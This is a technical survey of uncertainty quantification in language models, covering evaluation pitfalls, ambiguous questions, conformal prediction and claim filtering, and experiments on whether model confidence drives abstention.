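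Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that random labelling errors only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas labelling errors that correlate with the uncertainty score bias the comparison between scores. Suppose 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and half of each group are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. If the labelling rule marks 20 of the 50 long right answers as wrong, the AUROC of length as an uncertainty score rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

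Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with eight uncertainty methods, seven ways to judge correctness, four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when they judged answers by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when another language model was the judge. Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. They recommend such judges, but warn that a judge and an uncertainty score could share less visible biases, for instance if the same model states its confidence and grades the answers. *OpenHalDet* used a single judge, GPT-4o mini, for all its tasks.

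Even perfect labels show only whether an answer was right, not how uncertain the model should have been. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cases to test models' uncertainty. A program generates a company, decides whether it defaults, and writes a memo that leaves out some of the deciding facts. The exact probability of default given the memo is therefore known (12.3% in one example). Each of 16 models saw 25 memos with their outcomes before estimating the probabilities for new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in simulated peer review, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest in credit risk and in audits for leaked information.

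The benchmark can also test the usual measures. In two of the three simulations, a standard check of calibration across subgroups showed some error even for the true probabilities, because a finite sample of outcomes never matches them exactly. However, these tasks require estimating the probability of a stated event, which is simpler than judging a free-form answer.

### Image segmentation

Semantic segmentation avoids some of these difficulties. The model assigns every pixel in an image to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", so its answers can't differ in wording and checking them requires no judge. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) adds a small decoder to the image encoder of Meta's SAM2 and compares four uncertainty methods with the plain model's entropy.

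On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, an ensemble of ten decoders sharing one encoder had the best calibration and the best uncertainty estimates. It was much slower than the plain model and segmented slightly less accurately. The plain model was well calibrated, but its entropy was second worst at separating correctly labeled pixels from mislabeled ones. A method that trains the network to output its own uncertainty in a single run did worst on every measure.

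Their test of separation measures how often a wrong pixel has an uncertainty score above the median for its image. Half of all pixels meet this condition by construction, so a random score would get about 50%. The test can therefore rank methods, but it provides little evidence about whether a car could use the warnings, since warnings that cover half of every image would not help a driver.

### Questions with several right answers

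Most tests of text models use questions with one right answer. Asked for a drug for type 2 diabetes, a model could correctly name metformin, a sulfonylurea or several others. Tomov and colleagues study what such questions do to uncertainty scores. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and divide the total uncertainty as follows:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

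The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the variety of valid answers. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, which is the gap between the model and the truth.

When a question has one right answer, the first term is zero and the second, the epistemic part, is −ln p(right answer). Entropy is then a good guide to the epistemic part. A model that spreads its probability widely gives little to any answer, including the right one, so the epistemic part must be large. If the model is accurate overall, an answer that gets most of the probability is usually right, so the epistemic part is usually small.

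This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives three drugs a probability of one third each. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if all three are equally valid, but ln 3 (about 1.10) if only one is. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can give the correct value for both. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any distribution and any number of answers.

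To measure the effect, they needed the true distribution of answers to each question, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from one existing dataset and 2,553 from another, and named the results MAQA* and AmbigQA*. The table shows how well four scores ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover six models, but the ensemble combines three models at a time.

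| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, several scores ranked in the wrong direction.

The target in this test is stricter than most users need. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it counts as uncertain here because it never gives the other correct answer, "Anna". Wikipedia counts are also a debatable standard for how often a model should give each answer, though counts from other collections of text gave similar distributions. The counts do not affect the proof or the conclusion that a spread of answers can't by itself show that a model doesn't know the answer.

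Ambiguous questions also appear in tests that supposedly have none. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, report that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous. They improved error prediction by training separate predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, or by penalising ambiguous questions directly. Both methods require identifying the ambiguous questions first. On AmbigQA, the uncertainty scores did this barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, while a classifier trained on one model's activations reached 0.73.

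### Unclear questions

An unclear question can cause the opposite error. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. A set might contain "Which side supported the king in the English Civil War?", which has one right answer; "Name one side in the English Civil War", which has two; and "Which side supported him in the war?", which needs clarification.

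They tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1, and counted any valid answer as right. For an unclear question, only a request for clarification counted. They rated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which reflects how much the remaining answers improve as an evaluator discards the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three kinds |
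|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores got worse in every mixed setting, but most stayed well above zero. The scores can therefore still help catch plain errors on questions with several answers, even though they fail Tomov and colleagues' stricter test.

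Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several valid answers. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each has a negative log-likelihood of ln N, so the model appears less certain with ten good answers than with two. The scores are too low when a question is unclear. The models hardly ever responded with a clarifying question. They kept to one interpretation, so their samples agreed and their words had high probability. A developer who lowers the threshold for flagging answers in order to catch unclear questions will therefore also flag more good answers to questions that have several.

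Verbal confidence performed least consistently across models, scoring 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with one right answer. On unclear questions, it was the best score for two of the models. This suggests that some models can detect a gap in the question when asked about their confidence, even though their answers didn't mention it. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

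### Mistakes that a model repeats

Comparing a model's sampled answers can't reveal an error that appears in all of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied cases where all of a model's sampled answers are wrong and mean the same thing. Althoubi gives their figures for semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on repeated ones. The second figure is below 0.5 because answers that all mean the same thing have the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers have slightly more.

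The overall AUROC can be high even when an uncertainty score fails to detect repeated errors. If a fifth of a model's errors are repeated, and the AUROCs for repeated errors (0.46) and other errors (0.88) use the same right answers for comparison, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.80. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger.

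Written reasoning seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each model had the same weights in both conditions. For each problem, Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers match. If a model is wrong five times and answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.3.

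This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks, typically by about 0.13. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong repeatedly both with and without reasoning. This comparison matters because models make fewer errors with reasoning, so the problems they still get wrong might be harder.

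Reasoning may still help overall. It cut the share of problems that the model usually got wrong from 37% to 14%, which left fewer errors to detect, although sampling was less likely to expose those that remained. Reasoning can also reverse the meaning of a score. In the smaller model, answers with a high probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

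### Do the scores only measure consistency?

Chen and colleagues conclude that most uncertainty methods are a form of clustering, including semantic entropy and the graded methods that avoid hard groups. Clustering can show that data points lie close together, but not whether what they have in common is true.

They extend the argument to P(True), which they describe as testing whether an answer lies in a region of the model's activations associated with confidence. Their evidence is a plot in which activations with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. The plot is weak support because the model computes P(True) from its activations, so different values must come from different activations anyway. The argument is much stronger for methods that compare samples.

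One objection to Chen and colleagues' argument is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence, and that a confident wrong answer is a fault in the model rather than the score. They accept this distinction but answer that such a score would not guard against confident errors, and that researchers who report AUROC already judge scores by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Another objection is that consistency works well enough on average. They respond that the average consists largely of easy cases, and propose measuring how many errors a score catches when it is allowed to flag fewer than one in 1,000 right answers. Few current benchmarks are large enough to measure this precisely.

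Chen and colleagues exempt token probability from the critique, but dismiss it as performing poorly on free-form text. Token-based measures did better in newer tests. Perplexity beat semantic entropy on question answering in *OpenHalDet*, and average token entropy nearly matched semantic entropy in Braun and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues also exempt classifiers trained on hidden states with correct labels, which they recommend. Such a classifier can learn that a certain kind of confident answer tends to be false, which comparing samples can't reveal. But Tan and colleagues found that all four detection methods they tested, including some that don't rely on consistency, had clear limits on repeated errors. A probe that also used a second model did better.

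A second model helps because it may not make the same mistakes as the first. *Uncovering Confident Failures* takes the usual consistency score and adds a term for how much more answers differ between a few models of similar size than within each model. The combined score predicted errors better than consistency alone, and the new term helped most on tasks with a nearly unique correct answer. Models that learned the same misconception from similar training data would still give matching wrong answers.

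Comparing models also makes the problem of ambiguity worse. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, disagreement between three models was among the best scores on TriviaQA, at 0.85 to 0.87, but no better than guessing on MAQA*. For example, one MAQA* question is to name an essential component of the fire triangle. If the three models answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen", they are all correct even though they disagree completely.

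## Can an error rate be guaranteed?

An uncertainty score can rank answers, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. It works with any score, but a poor one makes the output less useful.

### From scores to a threshold

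The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the model has not trained on. It also needs a score that is higher when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction less well. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to an option. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the score of the right answer in each of the n labelled cases, called calibration cases.
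2. Sort these scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error level of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. For example, if a model gives four options 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the first two stay in the set. If it gives one option 97%, only that one stays.

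The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires the 99 old scores and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Barring ties, it falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The proof holds regardless of how the model works or how good the score is.

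The 90% is an average over questions. A method that covers 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones satisfies the guarantee if the two kinds are equally common. A doctor with a hard case therefore can't treat 90% as the chance that the set for that case contains the right diagnosis. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a user gets varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

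### What can be guaranteed for free text

Free text has no short list of candidates to score, so researchers have adapted the method in several ways. A system can satisfy each of the resulting guarantees without being useful.

| What the system does | Guarantee at a 10% error level | Useless way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a set of answers | The set contains a right answer for at least 90% of questions | Return every possible answer |
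| Removes risky claims from an answer | No false claim remains in at least 90% of answers | Remove everything |
| Abstains, with a limit on all questions | At most 10% of questions get a wrong answer | Never answer |
| Abstains, with a limit on answers given | At most 10% of the answers given are wrong | Never answer |

Sets of answers work well for multiple-choice questions. But for free text, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) argue in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* that there are too many possible texts to score and that users would find a set of texts hard to act on.

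Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the model say "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) states the rule formally: the system answers question x if its confidence g(x) is at least λ, and calibration sets λ. The guarantee is only as reliable as the rule researchers use to decide whether an answer matches the reference.

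According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), this earlier method limits the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets eight of those 20 wrong. It has then answered 8% of all questions wrongly, but 40% of its answers are wrong. The 2026 method targets the error rate among answers given, which matters more to someone reading an answer.

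### Removing risky claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims and gives each a confidence score. For each calibration answer, it finds the highest score among the false claims. If an answer has claims scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the last two are false, this value is 0.6. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error level, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these values, and the method keeps only the claims in new answers that score above it. By the same symmetry argument, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim.

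They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4, labelling 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. They scored confidence in each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many also contained it. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. A gain of about 15 percentage points required removing about a quarter of the claims on search-engine questions and about a tenth on competition maths. In one example, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, and the filtered answer kept only the blues guitarist.

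Comparing samples can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in all of them. Calibration can still account for such mistakes, but only by removing more claims. If more than 10% of answers contain a false claim that appears in all five further samples, the threshold for a 90% guarantee rises to the highest possible score and the filter deletes every claim.

Long answers are also hard to certify. If an answer makes 25 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, it has a 28% chance of containing no error.

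### The cost at stricter targets

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied claim filtering to models that search Wikipedia before answering. It used a target of 95% and counted a claim as supported only if the same model checked and confirmed it.

| Model and dataset | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
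| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

GPT-6 Luna's rate of fully supported answers on Natural Questions is about 98%, but this counts empty answers as fully supported. Out of 100 questions, a user would get about 15 fully supported answers, two with an unsupported claim, and 83 blanks. Without the filter, 65 of the 100 answers would be fully supported.

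These figures come from only 60 questions per dataset, 30 of them used for calibration. The threshold for 95% is then the highest of the 30 calibration values, so one high-scoring false claim can raise it enough to remove every claim from most answers. The score measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved passages, so a false claim on the right topic may score high.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results at a range of targets for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with ordinary retrieval. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 81% to 21% and the share of claims kept from 67% to 11%. The share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 77% to 89%, but the share of remaining claims that were supported fell from 90% to 87%. The stricter filter therefore seems to have helped mainly by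 leaving fewer claims that could be wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that strict targets often produced empty answers. They recommend measuring whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, since a filter can delete a false claim but can't supply the missing fact. They also found that, for filtering, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

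### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

A single threshold can be too strict for one kind of question and too lenient for another. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the labelled data to train a small network that predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then runs the ordinary procedure on the rest of the labelled data. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the network isn't trained on the cases that set the final threshold.

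They tested the method on long answers in eight categories, with a coverage target of 80%. For Google's Gemma-3 12B, a single threshold gave coverage from 65% for artworks to 88% for films, while the adaptive method gave 78% to 81%. These are averages over 100 random splits of the data. In a single split, coverage for a category typically varied by about six points, partly because each test set had only about 90 answers per category.

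The adaptive method spreads the errors more evenly but removes almost as many claims. Both methods removed roughly 80% to 90% of claims in most categories. For Gemma, they removed about 81% of the correct claims, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average.

### Chains of reasoning steps

Removing claims one by one can break an argument. In the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter deletes the earlier step, the later one loses its justification. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore introduced a version of the filter that draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if all the steps it depends on are also kept. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

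In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report that this approach can remove up to 60% of true claims at strict targets when it uses a hand-designed score. They instead learn the score from up to 30 features, such as a step's position in the graph. They train the score to keep more true claims, using a smooth approximation of the whole filtering procedure, and then use the original procedure at test time.

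In one maths problem, all 12 steps were correct but used a technique that the model rarely chose in other samples. The old score, based on how often a step reappeared, kept none of the steps, while the learned score kept nine. Across 202 maths problems at a 97% target, the learned score raised the average number of steps kept from 0.73 to 1.76 out of about seven, although coverage was slightly below the target. At targets of 98% and 99%, the method rejected every step. On a second dataset, the old score kept more steps at some of the middle targets.

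### Changing the settings after calibration

The symmetry argument fails if the new score comes from a different process than the calibration scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser changed only the temperature and the numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory.

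Lowering the temperature can exclude the right answer from the set. Suppose the threshold for inclusion is a probability of at least 20%. If the right answer has a probability of 31% at temperature 2 and 12% at temperature 0.5, the set includes it only at temperature 2.

The researchers tested eight models with up to about seven billion parameters at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated separately with each of 12 combinations of precision and temperature, including the test settings. The table shows results averaged over the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with a coverage target of 0.90.

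| Calibration | Coverage | Options in the set, out of about 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching settings | 0.902 | 7.1 |
| Other settings, average | 0.639 | 4.0 |
| Other settings, worst case | 0.508 | 2.6 |
| All settings pooled | 0.686 | 4.4 |
| Largest of the 12 thresholds | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| Largest threshold among plausible settings | 0.97 | 8.6 |

In the worst case, the method missed the right answer about half the time instead of a tenth. Other datasets were less sensitive. Average coverage fell from 0.912 to 0.827 on CommonsenseQA and stayed within a few points of the target on a dataset of phone commands. Some changes raised coverage, so an operator can't predict the effect without testing it.

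Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and always use the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for each setting they calibrated, but not for others. It added only 0.3 options on average here, probably because low temperatures already need a high threshold. At a higher temperature, where probabilities are more even, the same threshold would keep many more options. A second method tries to infer the current settings from the model's output and uses the largest threshold for any setting that seems plausible. It reserves part of the error allowance for wrong inferences, which makes its sets larger still.

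Even the valid sets are of little use on this test because they leave the user with seven of nine or ten options. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, matched sets contained about two.

### When the questions change

Chen and colleagues found that claim filtering also lost its guarantee when the test data differed from the calibration data or contained distractors. Coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Coverage is the probability of an event, so if the distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee weakens to 70% at worst. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies this kind of bound to a model calibrated on school maths, and reports that coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. But an operator seldom knows the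 distance for future cases.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another approach, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new prompt. This can help only if the calibration set contains such cases.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on nine kinds of changed data, including new topics, different class frequencies and reworded options. The models chose from a fixed list of options and were supposed to keep the error rate among their answers below 10%. Under one rule, they answered only when a conformal set contained a single option. The other rules used a certified threshold, which the researchers found by trying thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled data until they could no longer be 90% confident that the error rate was below 10%. Three training runs for each kind of change gave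 27 tests per model.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with one option | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Top option's probability, certified threshold | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |

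The comparison is somewhat unfair to conformal sets, which guarantee coverage, not the error rate among single-option answers. The learned score came much closer to the target by answering less often, but its error rate still exceeded 10% in some tests. When the researchers deleted the right option, leaving only wrong answers, the systems using this score still answered 64% of questions with the smaller model and 83% with the larger one.

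Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes a system has never seen. The model's most confident answers could always be wrong on a new kind of question. This nearly happened with customer messages to a bank and with financial news, where 30% to 60% of the 5% of decisions the smaller model was most confident about were wrong.

### Is a conditional guarantee useful?

The conditions are easiest to meet in a narrow, repetitive task. Suppose a company uses a model with fixed settings to send support requests to one of 12 departments. Staff already correct misdirected requests, which supplies fresh labels. Narrowing a request to two departments still saves work, and when the model abstains, someone only has to read one message. A 90% guarantee can then be accurate and require little extra work.

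A general chatbot meets few of these conditions. Its users ask new kinds of questions, its provider changes the model and settings, and checking a long answer claim by claim takes a lot of work. The guarantee also counts a wrong date in a biography the same as a wrong drug dose. A claim that the chatbot is "90% factual" would describe only the cases its developer calibrated on, and a customer would need to know how many answers the filter had left empty to reach that figure.

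An operator can detect a large drop in coverage by regularly labelling a random sample of live cases. Out of 30 cases, a method with 90% coverage should include the right answer in about 27, and one that has dropped to 64% in about 19. Detecting a drop to 85% would take a few hundred cases. These checks measure the current error rate directly, whatever has changed since calibration, and the operator can use the same labels to set a new threshold.

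## Do models act on their own uncertainty?

A conformal threshold is applied outside the model, so an operator can withhold a doubtful answer even when the model would have given it. A model that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would need less of this supervision. This requires an internal signal of uncertainty that also affects the model's behaviour.

A signal can be readable without having this effect. In the small adding network, for example, the correct sum was readable but never reached the output. A model may also use only part of the information it has.

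*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about uncertainty goes unused in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the test questions had no answer, for example because a necessary document was missing. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers took its highest score for a token that would start an answer and subtracted its highest score for a token that would start a phrase such as "Don't know". This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small network that read the contributions of selected components separately, before the model added them up, made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin. The network had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but it also beat the margin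 on two datasets it was not trained on.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment on whether a model's confidence affects whether it answers. The experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

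In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the token scores to improve calibration. They then showed the model its answer and asked for a verbal confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers had not yet mentioned abstaining, so that option could not influence either measure.

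Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the Phase 1 confidence C. With confidence as the only predictor, it is

P(abstain) = σ(2.75 − 4.87C)

so the chance of abstaining is 78% at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% at 0.9. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. The researchers put GPT-4o's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77%. The simple curve above crosses 50% at a confidence of only 0.56, so the exact threshold depends on what else the fit includes.

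GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it chose was 69.1%, only about five points above its accuracy on all questions. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure held here, withholding the 566 least confident Phase 1 answers would have left a set that was at least 81% correct. It may not have held, since the paper reports two quite different AUROCs, 0.81 and 0.62, for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

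A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, so Phase 3 intervened. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma. To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the Phase 2 format and computed a margin for each:

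margin = confidence in the best real option − confidence in abstaining

Researchers averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions with large margins and subtracted its average activations on 25 questions with small margins. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions by adding or subtracting the resulting vector. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence, and about 28% without steering.

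Phase 4 changed the rule instead of the confidence. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T between 0 and 100. Abstention rose with T, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions the model would answer. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.80C − 97.6

with C now in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's halfway point was only 46%, so it abstained far more often than the instruction required. DeepSeek's model gave its confidence and the threshold nearly equal weight, while Gemma gave more weight to the threshold. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

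### Did steering change confidence or the decision itself?

The margin used to build the steering vector includes the abstain option. In the large-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in the best real option and 0.12 in abstaining. In the small-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differ both in Gemma's confidence and in how close it came to abstaining, so the vector could encode a tendency to choose option 5, the abstain option.

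The researchers used only correct answers in both groups and spread them evenly over options 1 to 4, so the vector should not encode accuracy or a preferred option. It could still encode the inclination to abstain.

Their mediation analysis attributes 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift of confidence between the real options and abstaining, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But they measured the first path with the same margin. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the margin is negative, and the supposed mediator is nearly the outcome itself, measured on a finer scale.

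Without steering, Gemma's average confidence was 0.37 in the best real option and 0.25 in abstaining (option 5), a margin of 0.12. Any change that reduces such a margin by more than that will make the model abstain. Adding a large enough constant to the score of option 5 would have this effect, although the constant has nothing to do with how sure the model is of the other four options. Confidence in the real options fell as confidence in abstaining rose, but this does little to rule out such an explanation, because the five probabilities must add up to 1.

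A cleaner test would build the vector from Phase 1 activations, where confidence varies but the model can't abstain, and then add it in Phase 2. Kumaran and colleagues preferred Phase 2 activations because a steering vector usually works best in the setting it came from. They found that Gemma's Phase 1 activations, just before the answer, predict both the probability-based and the verbal confidence. So information about confidence is present before abstaining is possible, but this doesn't show that the steering vector affects abstention by changing that information.

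On the present evidence, a direction in Gemma's middle layers controls abstention, and confidence measured beforehand predicts abstention in all four models analysed. Confidence seems likely to be part of the cause of abstention. The 59-point swing from steering is, on its own, weaker evidence for this than its size suggests.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Pushing a model towards abstaining is useful only if it works mainly on questions where abstaining is right. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that control their margin. They gave every attention head and feed-forward network an adjustable gate and trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them, and selected the components whose gates resisted, about 5% of components in the typical model.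 Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining.

Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two changes are nearly equal in size, so the intervention mostly lowered the threshold for declining without making the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

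The labels for the components are also too simple. Removing the components that favour answering switched far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), although it should have produced more abstention. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

A question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model never learned. For the second kind, Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that found circuits that recognise known entities, such as people, and linked hallucinations to their misfires. For example, a model might recognise a scientist's name from thousands of citations and start to answer a question about her birthplace, although its training data never mentioned where she was born.

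Vision-language models may also be asked questions that the image does not support. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer LLaVA-1.6, a model with about seven billion parameters. They made training questions unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or deleting the correct option. They then picked features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. Steering strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features, with a larger effect when the abstention features were already active.

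The table shows results on the UNK-VQA benchmark. The harmonic mean is low if either of the other two columns is low.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Constant added to the abstain option's score | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
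| Steering with ordinary activations | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Steering with sparse features | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Steering with sparse features did best, by half a point over steering with ordinary activations. The constant, which is the baseline that the Gemma experiment lacked, achieved about a third of the improvement even though it contains no information about any particular question.

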